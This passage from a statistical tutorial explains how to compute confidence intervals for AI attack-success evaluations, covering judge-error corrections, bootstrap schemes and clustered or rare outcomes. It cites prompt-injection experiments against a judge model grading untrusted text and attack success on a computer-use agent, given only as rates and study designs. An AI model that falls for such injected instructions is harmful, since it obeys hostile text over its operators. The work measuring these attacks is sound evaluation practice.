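$$\hat{p}_\lambda=\bar{y}+\lambda\,(\hat{q}_{\text{test}}-\hat{q}_{\text{cal}}).$$

With $\lambda=0$ this is the human rate alone, and with $\lambda=1$ it is ordinary PPI. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that $\lambda=1/\hat{J}$ gives exactly the Rogan–Gladen estimate. PPI++ chooses the weight with the lowest variance. If people label $h$ random outcomes and the judge alone labels $n$ others, that weight is

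$$\lambda^*=\frac{n}{n+h}\cdot\frac{J\,p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}.$$

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare these methods with an estimator based on the efficient influence function (EIF), a tool from statistical theory for finding the lowest variance that an estimator can reach in large samples. For yes-or-no labels, the EIF estimator is simple. Let $\hat\mu_1$ be the share of the judge's successes that people confirm, $\hat\mu_0$ the share of its failures that people find to be successes, and $\hat{q}_{\text{all}}$ the judge's rate over all $n+h$ outcomes. Then

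$$\hat{p}_{\text{EIF}}=\hat{q}_{\text{all}}\,\hat\mu_1+(1-\hat{q}_{\text{all}})\,\hat\mu_0.$$

Suppose people label a sample of 200 from 1,200 outcomes. The judge flags 30 of the 200 as successes, of which people confirm 18, and it misses two successes among the other 170. The human-labelled success rate is therefore 10%. But the judge flags 15% of the sample and only 12.5% of all 1,200 outcomes, so the sample probably contains too many successes. The EIF estimate, which adjusts for this difference, is $0.125\times0.6+0.875\times2/170$, or 8.5%.

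Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, this estimator, PPI++ with the best weight and maximum likelihood all have the same variance,

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{h}\left(1-\frac{n}{n+h}\,\rho^2\right),\qquad\rho^2=\frac{J^2\,p(1-p)}{q(1-q)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between human and judge labels. Ordinary PPI has a higher variance, and the Rogan–Gladen estimate has the highest of these corrected estimates. The next table gives the standard errors for the example judge, with 200 random human labels and 1,000 other outcomes. The last column shows the bias if the success rate in the calibration sample is ten points higher than in the test, which is $(1-\lambda J)$ times the difference.

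| Method | Weight $\lambda$ | Standard error | Bias after a ten-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0 | 1.9 points | 10 points |
| PPI++ or EIF | 0.51 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| PPI | 1 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.18 | 2.2 | 0 |

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is the noisiest, but it is the only one that stays unbiased when the success rate differs between calibration and test. The other methods need human labels from a random sample of the outcomes under test. Applying PPI to the original calibration sample of 100 successes and 100 failures would give $0.12-(0.475-0.5)=0.145$, or 14.5%, which is further from 8.2% than the uncorrected 12%.

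With PPI++, how much the judge helps depends on $\rho^2$. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) uses simulations to derive a rule of thumb that a judge is worth using if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4 and too poor to use below 0.2. The example judge has a $\rho^2$ of 0.52 at a true rate of 8.2%, but only 0.13 at a true rate of 1%, because false positives then outnumber real successes. Arawjo's software does not report results with fewer than 15 human labels.

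Testers can reduce the variance further by using the judge's labels to choose which outcomes people check, provided they weight each human label by the inverse of its chance of selection. Chen and colleagues give a general formula for such designs. In the example, people could check all 120 flagged outcomes and a random 80 of the other 880, counting each success among those 80 as 11. The standard error would be about 1.3 points, but the 80 would contain only about one missed success on average, so an exact interval for the unflagged outcomes would be safer than a normal one.

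### Where the 2026 papers disagree

Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan–Gladen estimate, while Chen and colleagues recommend PPI++ or the EIF estimator. Their mathematics is compatible, but their advice differs because they assume different calibration samples. Lee and colleagues expect testers to collect human labels once and reuse them for new tests with different success rates. Chen and colleagues assume that people label a random part of each test, and leave differences between calibration and test data for future work.

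Their experiments also produced Rogan–Gladen intervals of very different widths. On human votes between chatbots, Lee and colleagues' 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide. On similar data, Chen and colleagues' 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide and contained the true rate every time, while PPI++ and EIF gave intervals 27 to 30 points wide with close to 90% coverage. Chen and colleagues had only 41 to 49 human labels for each pair of models, and their judges had a $J$ between 0.14 and 0.46, which is a much harder case than the example above.

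A more serious disagreement concerns whether error rates measured on one model apply to another. Lee and colleagues assume that they do, because testers usually keep the same judge and prompt, though they acknowledge that response length or style may affect the judge. Fiedler derives the large-sample bias when they do not. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the tested model exceed the calibration values by $\Delta s_1$ and $\Delta s_0$, the bias is

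$$\frac{p\,\Delta s_1-(1-p)\,\Delta s_0}{J_{\text{cal}}}.$$

When attacks rarely succeed, the specificity term has the largest effect on the corrected rate. If the example judge's specificity is really 97% on the tested model instead of 95%, the corrected rate is 2.2 points too low, which is a large error when the true rate is 8.2%.

Fiedler tested this on two models' answers to exam questions, measuring the judge's error rates on one model and applying them to both. In biology, the first model was 4.8 points more accurate, but the Rogan–Gladen comparison estimated that it was 33 points less accurate, with an interval from −49 to −19. In mathematics, the true difference was 0.3 points, which was outside the interval of −16 to −3. The judge's $J$ did not differ significantly between the two models in mathematics, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that reusing error rates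 is safe. PPI++ with separate labels for each model did much better, although its interval of 6 to 24 points in biology still missed the true difference.

These questions had known answers and were not attacks, but the evidence from attacks is also a reason not to reuse old labels. Timm and colleagues found that their judge's error rates varied with the subject of the request and the model under test. A tester who does reuse old labels should therefore check them against at least a small new sample from each model.

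Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, question the emphasis on unbiased estimates. They estimate the success rate and the judge's error rates together by maximum likelihood, but keep the error rates within 75% credible intervals computed from the human labels. This adds some bias but lowers the variance. On real data, including unsafe answers from a language model, the mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with PPI++ or EIF. A version that treats outcomes separately according to the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. These results are for the accuracy of the estimate, not for interval coverage, which bias can reduce. When successes are rare, the bias depends mostly on the false-positive rate. At a true success rate of 8.2%, an error in the false-positive rate matters 11 times as much as an equal error in sensitivity.

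### When the correction fails

When a judge performs near chance, $J$ is close to zero. The judge's rate then hardly changes with the true rate, and the Rogan–Gladen formula divides by a number close to zero. In Fiedler's biology test, one judge had an estimated $J$ of 0.09 on one model, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25, and the interval for the corrected accuracy ran from 0% to 100%. PPI++ handles this case better because its weight on the judge's labels also approaches zero, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

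The corrected rate is negative whenever the rate the judge reports is lower than its estimated false-positive rate. This happens easily when successes are rare. At a true rate of 1%, the example judge labels about 5.9% of attempts as successes. A calibration sample of 100 failures has a 38% chance of containing six or more false positives, which is enough to make the corrected rate negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity from three labels, and three of its four corrected rates were negative.

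Researchers often replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this whenever the judge flags less than 3.2% of outcomes, because 3.2% is the judge's estimated false-positive rate. But that estimate comes from three mistakes in 94 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 9%. Attacks may also have succeeded even when the corrected rate is zero. If the example judge flags 5% of 1,000 outcomes, the corrected rate is 0%, but the upper end of the interval is 5.3%.

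Uncertainty about the judge's error rates also affects comparisons. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected for judge errors separately in two experimental conditions, which reduced the difference between them from 11.3 to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. It drew plausible error rates from beta distributions, which avoids treating a judge as perfect when it makes no mistakes in the calibration sample.

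If the judge reports no successes ($\hat{q}=0$), the Rogan–Gladen estimate is zero or negative, whatever the true rate. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe an automated check on a food-ordering agent. The check flagged none of 100 conversations, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. They conclude that without independent human data, a reported rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate.

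Human data on sensitivity can provide such a limit. The judge's rate $q$ is at least $s_1p$, so $p$ cannot exceed $q/s_1$. If a judge flags none of 1,000 independent outcomes, the exact one-sided 97.5% upper bound for $q$ is 0.37%. If it flagged 90 of 100 real successes in calibration, the matching lower bound for its sensitivity is 82%. With at least 95% confidence, the true rate is then below 0.45%, provided the judge is as sensitive in the test as it was in calibration. If a judge flagged none of 23 known successes in calibration, the lower bound for its sensitivity is zero, so the true rate has no upper limit even when the judge flags nothing in the test.

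## When resampling is preferred

Every standard error so far has come from a formula derived for that kind of estimate. The correction for judge errors required three derivatives, and the prediction for large attack budgets required a matrix of trigamma functions. The bootstrap replaces the derivation with computation. The tester treats the observed data as a stand-in for the population, draws many new samples from them, and measures how much the estimate varies across those samples.

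### The procedure

1. Choose the unit of resampling, usually whatever the testers drew independently, such as a prompt.
2. Draw as many units as the data contain, at random and with replacement, keeping all the outcomes that belong to each unit.
3. Recompute the whole estimate from the redrawn data, including every intermediate step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically 1,000 to 10,000 times.
5. Turn the spread of the recomputed estimates into an interval.

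In the test with 30 successes in 150 prompts, each redraw samples 150 prompts with replacement, so some prompts appear two or three times and about 37% don't appear at all. One redraw might contain 27 successes and the next 34. The standard deviation of the success rates across redraws is the bootstrap standard error.

### From redraws to an interval

There are several ways to carry out step 5. Let $\hat\theta$ be the original estimate, $\theta^*$ the estimate from a redraw, and $Q(u)$ the value below which a share $u$ of the redrawn estimates fall.

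The percentile interval is the middle 95% of the redrawn estimates, from $Q(0.025)$ to $Q(0.975)$.

The basic interval assumes that redrawn estimates vary around $\hat\theta$ in the same way as $\hat\theta$ varies around the true value. If redrawn estimates can be far above $\hat\theta$, then $\hat\theta$ may be far above the true value, so the interval should extend further below $\hat\theta$ than above it. The interval runs from $2\hat\theta-Q(0.975)$ to $2\hat\theta-Q(0.025)$, where $Q$ is the quantile function of the redrawn estimates.

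The studentised interval also allows for a standard error that changes with the estimate. Each redraw gives a ratio $t^*=(\theta^*-\hat\theta)/\mathrm{SE}^*$, where $\mathrm{SE}^*$ is the standard error computed from that redraw. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these ratios, $t_{0.025}$ and $t_{0.975}$, replace the −1.96 and 1.96 of the normal interval. The interval then runs from $\hat\theta-t_{0.975}\,\mathrm{SE}$ to $\hat\theta-t_{0.025}\,\mathrm{SE}$.

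The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval takes different percentiles of the redrawn estimates. For the lower end, it replaces 0.025 with

$$\Phi\!\left(z_0+\frac{z_0-1.96}{1-a\,(z_0-1.96)}\right),$$

and for the upper end it uses the same expression with +1.96. Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The bias term $z_0$ depends on the share of redrawn estimates below $\hat\theta$, and is zero if that share is one half. The acceleration $a$ measures skewness.

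The usual way to find $a$ is the jackknife, an older resampling method that involves no randomness. The tester leaves out one unit at a time and recomputes the estimate, which gives $n$ values $\hat\theta_{(i)}$ with average $\hat\theta_{(\cdot)}$. Their skewness gives $a$, and their spread gives a standard error:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{jack}}=\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\hat\theta_{(i)}-\hat\theta_{(\cdot)}\bigr)^2}.$$

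The jackknife recomputes the estimate with one observation left out at a time, or one cluster at a time if the data are clustered. It needs only $n$ recomputations, but it fails for medians and other quantiles. For example, if 18 attack runs all have different success rates, leaving out any of the nine lowest makes the median equal to the tenth-lowest rate, and leaving out any other run makes it equal to the ninth-lowest. The standard error then depends only on the gap between those two rates.

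For a single rate, the binomial distribution gives the result of unlimited redraws exactly, so it is easy to compare the intervals.

| Interval | 30 of 150 | 2 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 14.0% to 26.7% | 0% to 5% |
| Basic | 13.3% to 26.0% | −1% to 4% |
| Studentised | 14.0% to 26.9% | 0.1% to no upper limit |
| BCa | 14.0% to about 27% | 0% to 7% |
| Wilson, for comparison | 14.4% to 27.1% | 0.6% to 7.0% |

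With 30 successes, the choice of interval hardly matters. With two, the upper ends of the percentile and basic intervals are well below that of the Wilson interval. The studentised interval fails because 13% of resamples contain no successes and so have a standard error of zero. The BCa interval does best, although its lower end is still zero, which is impossible given two observed successes.

In *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, Hesterberg (2014) notes that people tend to use the bootstrap for small samples and classical formulas for large ones, and calls this backward. Percentile intervals are too narrow in small samples because the bootstrap variance of an average divides by $n$ where the usual estimate divides by $n-1$, and because the percentiles, unlike Student's t distribution, don't account for uncertainty in the standard error. For roughly normal data, a percentile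 interval is about 97% as wide as the t interval with 50 units, 91% with 20, and 63% with five. Hesterberg suggests moving the percentiles outwards to compensate.

### Why a plain average does not need it

If an attack succeeds on 20% of 150 prompts and a tester resamples those prompts with replacement, the number of successes in each resample follows a binomial distribution with a success probability of 20%. With unlimited resamples, the bootstrap standard error is therefore exactly $\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, or 3.3 points. A thousand resamples estimate it with a random error of about 2% of its value.

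Miller calls the bootstrap "unnecessary unless a complicated sampling scheme or estimator is being used". Bootstrapping also still requires accounting for clusters, because resampling related questions individually gives the same wrong result as the naive formula.

*Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026), from the job-search company Indeed, compares bootstrap and normal intervals in 2,000 simulated tests of a four-category classifier with 70% accuracy. Each test had 200 inputs and five runs per input. Resampling whole inputs gave percentile intervals with 95.2% coverage and an average width of 5.92 points. The normal interval based on each input's average had 94.7% coverage and a width of 5.94 points. The BCa correction made no measurable difference to the accuracy intervals, but it slightly and consistently improved the intervals for Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement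 that is not a simple average.

The bootstrap is convenient for anyone who wants a single method, because the same code works after a change of metric or sampling scheme. However, it does not give a better interval for an average.

### The unit determines the question

The earlier test had 100 prompts, ten attempts on each, a success rate of 20% and an intraclass correlation of 0.5. A tester could resample these data in at least four ways.

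| What the tester redraws | Standard error | Repetition it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts within each prompt | 0.85 points | New attempts on the same 100 prompts |
| Single attempts from the pool of 1,000 | 1.26 | 1,000 new prompts with one attempt each |
| Whole prompts, with all ten attempts | 2.95 | 100 new prompts with ten attempts each |
| Prompts, then attempts within each | 3.07 | 100 new prompts, with chance within prompts counted almost twice |

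Wang calls the variation in the first row prediction noise, as opposed to data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. The cluster bootstrap redraws whole prompts and captures both, because the results of each prompt's ten attempts already include prediction noise. The hierarchical bootstrap also redraws attempts within each chosen prompt, which adds prediction noise a second time.

Indeed's simulation shows how much this can matter. All the intervals below use the same 200 inputs and five runs.

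| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster bootstrap | 95.2% | 5.9 points |
| Hierarchical bootstrap | 98.9% | 7.8 |
| Redraw inputs, keep one random run of each | 100.0% | 12.7 |
| Take the majority label of five runs, then redraw inputs | 0.0% | 8.9 |

Keeping one run per input gives the uncertainty of a single-run test, even though the estimate averages five runs. Using the majority label fails because it estimates a different quantity. If each attack attempt independently had a 20% chance of success, a majority of three attempts would succeed only 10.4% of the time. Resampling cannot turn an interval for the majority success rate into a good interval for the per-attempt rate.

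The simulated inputs had an intraclass correlation of only 0.025, which exaggerates the differences between the schemes. The double counting made the hierarchical intervals 31% wider than the cluster intervals. The hierarchical intervals would be only about 6% wider with five attempts per input and a correlation of 0.5, which is more typical of repeated attacks.

A chart that shows "bootstrap error bars" without naming the resampled unit is therefore ambiguous. Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026) gives the example of an Anthropic chart labeled "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". The label suggests that the problems stayed fixed, but it doesn't specify whether the bars show one standard error or a confidence interval, or at what level. In the example with 100 prompts, a bar could extend 0.85 points either way if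 it showed one standard error for the same prompts, or 5.8 points if it showed a 95% interval for new prompts.

### Estimates that justify the cost

The bootstrap is most useful when an estimate is computed in several steps. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time. It fits a curve to the model's results on many tasks, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones. METR computes its intervals by redrawing task families, then tasks, then attempts (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). Each redraw changes the family sizes, so METR recomputes the weights every time. A formula for the interval would have to account for how sampling error at all three levels affects both the weights and the fitted curve.

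Resampling whole prompts would also correct the interval for the anchored prediction of success within 1,000 attempts. If the tester refits the exponent and recomputes the observed rate on each resample, the interval includes the errors that the published one leaves out. For a rate corrected for judge errors, the tester would resample the attack outcomes, the human-labelled successes and the human-labelled failures separately, because they are separate samples.

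Resampling also works well for ratios computed from clustered data. *Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models protect users from rental scams, using 300 conversations built from 20 scenario families. One model intervened in 58 of 240 scam conversations, and in 28 of those 58 (48%) its first intervention correctly identified the problem. Both counts depend on which families the test includes, so Xu and colleagues redraw whole families and recompute both counts each time. They discard any redraw without interventions, because the ratio is then undefined.

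### Redrawing attack runs and test items together

The best worked example for attacks is *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, by David Gros and Adam Gleave. They compared several layouts for a prompt that asks a judge model to grade untrusted text. For each layout, three attacker models each ran six randomised searches, one per seed. They then tested the best attack from each of the 18 runs on the same 60 new items. Runs and items are crossed sources of variation, because the best attack from every run was tested on every item.

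Gros and Gleave resampled the data 10,000 times. Each time, they drew six runs with replacement from each attacker's six and 60 items with replacement from the 60, using the same redrawn items for both layouts in a comparison. They then recomputed every run's success rate, summarised each layout's 18 rates, and subtracted one summary from the other.

The summary was either the mean or the 75th percentile, which gives more weight to the most successful attacks. The table shows results for GPT-5.4 when grading mathematics answers. In each row, the difference is the success rate when the untrusted text is inside a mock tool result, minus the rate for an ordinary layout.

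| Ordinary layout | Difference in means | Difference in 75th percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one user message | 31.6 points (13.1 to 49.9) | 53.8 points (7.1 to 84.2) |
| Instructions in a system message | 17.1 points (−2.4 to 37.6) | 7.5 points (−6.7 to 67.1) |

The last interval extends 14 points below the estimate and 60 above it, which no formula of the form "estimate plus or minus a margin" could produce. The 75th percentile of 18 rates lies between the 13th and 14th in order. With the system-message layout, the rates had a mean of 43% and a standard deviation of 42 points, so many of them must have been near 0% or 100%. A redraw with a few more weak runs can move the percentile from one group to the other. This interval is rough, because all its information about the upper tail comes from a handful of runs. (The highest of the 18 rates would be worse still, since the bootstrap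 fails for maxima, as the next section explains.)

For the first difference in means, 31.6 points, treating the 18 × 60 outcomes for each layout as independent would give a margin of 4 points, and treating the 18 runs as a simple random sample would give about 25. The published margin is about 18, which is smaller than 25 mainly because drawing six runs from each attacker keeps the mix of attackers fixed. The interval therefore applies to new seeds and new items with these three attackers. A tester who wanted to generalise to other attacker models would have to redraw the attackers too, but with three attackers there are only ten distinct redraws. Even for these attackers, the intervals are slightly too narrow, because dividing by six instead of five in each group makes the part of the standard error due to seeds about 9% too small.

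*Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) cites a proof by the statistician Peter McCullagh that crossed data have no perfect bootstrap. McCullagh also showed that redrawing rows and columns (here, runs and items) independently slightly overstates the variance of an average. This happens because an outcome's weight in a redraw is the number of times its run appears multiplied by the number of times its item appears. Each count has a mean of 1 and an average square of about 2, so the product has a variance of about $2\times2-1=3$, compared with 1 in an ordinary bootstrap. The method therefore counts the variation specific to each combination of run and item about three times. That variation usually contributes little, because the formula for the average's variance divides it by the number of runs times the number of items.

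Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, found that the method remains reasonable when many combinations are missing, as when testers try each attack on only some of the prompts. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that it is valid for averages and smooth functions of the data when there are many runs and many items. The proof does not guarantee validity with only 18 runs.

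### When redraws contain too little information

A redraw can contain only what the testers observed. If no attack succeeded, every redraw has a rate of zero, and both ends of a percentile, basic or BCa interval are zero. One model that Xu and colleagues tested did not intervene in any of the 240 scam conversations, and its bootstrap interval ran from 0.0% to 0.0%. The exact upper limit would be 1.5% even if the conversations were independent.

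A similar problem affects paired comparisons. In the earlier example with 200 prompts, five succeed only on model A and none only on model B, so no redraw can show a higher success rate on model B. The percentile interval for the difference runs from 0.5 to 5.0 percentage points and, like the normal interval, wrongly suggests a significant difference.

A few successes in a single cluster are almost as uninformative. In the computer-use test of Claude Opus 5, all 15 successes in 2,800 attempts came from one of 14 scenarios. Resampling the scenarios gives an interval from 0% to 1.6%, and 35% of the resamples contain no successes. If 22% of all possible scenarios were as vulnerable as that one and attacks never succeeded in the rest, the true rate would be 1.65%, which is outside the interval. Yet a sample of 14 scenarios would still contain at most one vulnerable scenario 15% of the time.

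### Measured coverage for independent outcomes

Bowyer and colleagues simulated the percentile bootstrap with 10,000 redraws for each dataset. For a single rate, its coverage was well below the intended level in small samples, as was the normal interval's. Redrawing whole clusters did not fix this when there were few clusters. They also tested F1 scores with 3 to 100 items, drawing the true shares of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives from a uniform distribution. The bootstrap intervals again had too little coverage.

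An exact calculation for 100 prompts and a true success rate of 2% gives the percentile interval a coverage of about 87%. The normal interval has practically the same coverage, for the same reason.

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, measured confidence interval coverage for text classifiers with 50% to 95% accuracy. By symmetry, the results also apply to attack success rates of 5% to 50%. At a 5% attack success rate, the percentile bootstrap had 66% coverage with 20 observations and 38% with ten. The BCa interval was better, but still unreliable below about 75 observations.

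Anglin proposes adding one artificial success and one artificial failure to the data before redrawing. With 0 successes in 200 prompts, this gives an interval from 0% to 1.5%, instead of one with zero width. In the simulations, coverage was about 95% or higher for all the rates and sample sizes. For F1, the tester adds one artificial true positive, false positive, true negative and false negative. When 10% of the items were positive and the sample had 30 to 100 items, the ordinary bootstrap's coverage rarely reached 90%, while the adjusted version's was almost always near 95%. Adding more artificial data can reduce coverage. With two successes and two failures, it sometimes fell as low as 25%, because the added data pulled estimates from small samples too far towards 50%.

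### Measured coverage for clustered outcomes

Anglin also simulated samples of texts by 5 to 50 people, with about 3 texts per person in one version and about 30 in the other. Anglin simulated 1,000 samples for each number of people. The classifier was right 90% of the time on average, and the intraclass correlation was about 0.1.

One competitor was the Wilson interval with an effective sample size. With $n$ clusters of $m$ outcomes each, the effective sample size is

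$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}\left(\frac{1.96}{t_{n-1}}\right)^2,$$

where $t_{n-1}$ is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. The first factor is the familiar correction for clustering, and the second allows for having few clusters. The Agresti–Coull interval can use the same number. For 20 prompts with 30 attempts each and $\rho=0.11$, 600 attempts count as about 126. With a success rate of 10%, the Wilson interval then runs from 5.9% to 16.5%, compared with 7.8% to 12.7% for 600 independent attempts.

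| Method, for 20 people with about 30 texts each | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Cluster bootstrap with artificial data | 91.7% |
| Hierarchical bootstrap with artificial data | 94.7% |
| Agresti–Coull, corrected for clustering only | 93.0% |
| Agresti–Coull, corrected for clustering and few clusters | 94.7% |

Without the artificial data, the cluster bootstrap had less than 90% coverage with fewer than 20 people. An Agresti–Coull interval with no correction for clustering averaged only about 65% coverage. The fully corrected Wilson interval performed about as well as the fully corrected Agresti–Coull interval.

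These results differ from Indeed's, in which the cluster bootstrap was accurate and the hierarchical one too wide, mostly because of the number of clusters. With 200 inputs, the cluster bootstrap gives the right width. With 20 people, it is about 9% too narrow. At 30 texts per person, double counting in the hierarchical bootstrap adds about 10% to the width, so the two errors nearly cancel. At three texts per person it adds about 22%, and Anglin found those intervals too wide. For ten attempts per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, it would add only 4%, too little to offset the narrowing caused by having only 20 prompts. The hierarchical bootstrap is not a general remedy for few clusters. The corrected Wilson interval accounts for the small number of clusters directly, although it needs a good estimate of $\rho$.

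Anglin's clustered simulations did not include rare outcomes. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) partly fills that gap. Dong measured how often an AI auditor flags faulty code, using 110 programs for 56 problems, and correct code, using 150 programs for 143 problems. Dong computed the confidence intervals by resampling whole problems. To check the intervals, Dong simulated 400 datasets with the same numbers of programs per problem and an agreement of 0.5 between programs for the same problem, then resampled each dataset 600 times.

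Nominal 95% intervals had about 80% coverage with 56 problems and about 89% with 143 when the true rate was 3%. Coverage was close to 95% at rates of 16% and above, the range of Dong's main results. The simulation was small, so the 80% figure has a standard error of about two points, but the 15-point shortfall is much larger than that. Dong discarded two other interval constructions, both for paired comparisons, which had coverage of 42% and 7.5%.

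At a success rate of 3%, 110 programs contain about three successes, from two or three problems, and those few problems determine the whole interval. This is true even though 56 clusters would pass the rough minimum of 50 from the section on the central limit theorem. A tester should therefore count the clusters with at least one success as well as the total number of clusters.

### Matching the method to the data

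| Data and estimate | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| One rate, independent prompts | Wilson interval, or Clopper–Pearson if coverage must never fall below 95% |
| No successes | Exact upper bound, with an effective sample size if the attempts are clustered |
| Average rate, many prompts with several attempts each, successes on many of them | Clustered standard error or cluster bootstrap, which give nearly the same interval |
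| Average rate, few clusters or successes in only a few | Wilson or Clopper–Pearson interval with an effective sample size corrected for few clusters |
| Two models on the same prompts | Paired standard error, or an exact test if they disagree on only a few prompts |
| Relative reduction in success | Delta method on the log scale, or two exact bounds if either count is very small |
| Success within $k$ attempts, $k\le m$ | Combinatorial estimate for each prompt, with a standard error across prompts |
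| Success within $k$ attempts, $k>m$ | Fitted model, redrawing prompts and refitting each time |
| F1 score of an attack filter | Transformed Wilson interval, or bootstrap with artificial data |
| Rate corrected for judge errors | Rogan–Gladen with the adjusted interval, or PPI++ if people labelled a random part of the test |
| Quantile across attack runs, or an estimate with several steps | Bootstrap of the highest unit that the testers sampled at random |
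| Every attack run tried on every prompt | Bootstrap that redraws runs and prompts independently |

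## Optimised attacks and random perturbations

Researchers use "robustness" to mean the share of inputs that survive a fixed list of attacks, the success rate of the strongest attack on the list, or the size of change that provably cannot alter a prediction. Each quantity needs its own kind of confidence interval.

### Several attacks on each input

A common test runs several attacks on every input and counts the input as a failure if any of them succeeds. Suppose a classifier mislabels 40 of 500 images with no attack. Of the other 460, it mislabels 110 under attack A and 90 under attack B, including 50 that it mislabels under both. The attacks therefore add 150 errors, leaving 310 images classified correctly and a robust accuracy of 62%. Each image gives one yes-or-no outcome, so the earlier intervals apply. The Wilson interval runs from 57.7% to 66.1%.

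Under attack A alone, the accuracy would be 70%. Let $y_{ij}=1$ if the classifier gets input $i$ wrong under attack $j$. Then

$$\mathrm{E}\Bigl[\max_j y_{ij}\Bigr]\ge\max_j\,\mathrm{E}[y_{ij}].$$

The left side is the model's error rate when an attacker can pick the best attack for each input (38% in the example), and the right side is its error rate under the best single attack (30%). Estimating the left side causes no selection bias if the list of attacks was fixed before the test, because the maximum over attacks is part of how each input's outcome is defined. The same is true for attacks that search for the most damaging change to each input separately.

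Robust accuracy under a fixed list of attacks is only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst permitted change. The interval's upper end of 66.1% is therefore also a valid upper limit for this worst-case accuracy, but its lower end is not a valid lower limit. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed robust.

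### The strongest attack, chosen after the test

Suppose instead that a tester tries five attacks, each on its own independent set of 100 inputs, and reports the highest success rate. If all five have a true rate of 30%, each estimate has a standard error of 4.6 points. The largest of five independent standard normal values averages 1.16, so the highest estimate averages about $30+1.16\times4.6$, or 35%. The ordinary 95% interval around it also lies entirely above the true rate more often than it should.

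| Attacks compared | Average of the highest rate | Chance that its normal interval lies entirely above 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% |
| 5 | 35% | 10% |
| 20 | 39% | 35% |
| 100 | 42% | 88% |

Running all the attacks on the same inputs reduces the bias, because a sample of easy inputs raises every rate and does not affect which attack has the highest. If the outcomes of any two attacks have a correlation of 0.6, the highest of five rates averages about 33%. The bias also nearly disappears if one attack is clearly the best. An attack with a true rate of 50% would have a higher measured rate than four attacks with true rates of 30% in more than 99% of such tests.

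The delta method fails when the true rates are tied, because the maximum isn't differentiable there. Raising any one of five tied rates raises the maximum by the same amount, but lowering it leaves the maximum unchanged. The error of the highest estimate therefore behaves like the largest of five normal errors, which has a positive mean. Unlike the bias from a smooth function, this mean shrinks at the same $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate as the standard error, so a larger test doesn't make it negligible by comparison.

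The ordinary bootstrap fails for a related reason. Suppose the five observed rates are 25%, 28%, 30%, 32% and 35%, which is about the spread that equal true rates of 30% would produce. Bootstrap samples are drawn as if these accidental gaps were real, and the maximum is then selected again in every redraw. If the tester redraws each test set separately, the redrawn maxima average about 37%, and the percentile interval runs from 31% to 45%, which misses the true 30%. The basic interval, from 25% to 39%, shifts in the right direction but has no general guarantee either. More inputs do not fix the problem, because the accidental gaps shrink at the same rate as the standard errors.

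*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026), which certifies the behaviour of control systems, requires either that the event of interest be fixed independently of the samples or that the inference cover all candidate events simultaneously. The same rule applies here.

A fresh test set makes the choice of attack independent of the data used to estimate its success rate. If the winning attack succeeds on 31 of 100 new inputs, the 95% Wilson interval for its rate runs from 22.8% to 40.6%. Another attack might be stronger, so only the lower limit also holds for the strongest attack's rate.

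Simultaneous intervals need no new data. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error rate by the number of attacks, so each of the five gets a 99% interval and the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.58. The attack with an observed rate of 35% then has an interval from 22.7% to 47.3%. All five intervals contain the true rates in about 95% of tests, so the tester can choose which attack to report after seeing the results. For a search through thousands of candidate attacks, a fresh test set is usually more practical.

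### A guaranteed radius from random noise

Randomized smoothing gives a lower bound on robustness that does not depend on which attacks are tried. It replaces a classifier with a smoothed one, which returns the class that the original classifier is most likely to predict when normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to every pixel. The system estimates this class by classifying many noisy copies of the image and taking the most common result.

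Call that probability $p_A$. If it is above one half, Cohen and colleagues prove that no change smaller than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's prediction, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. They measure a change by the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. A change of size 1.0 could alter one pixel by the full range of 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by eight levels each.

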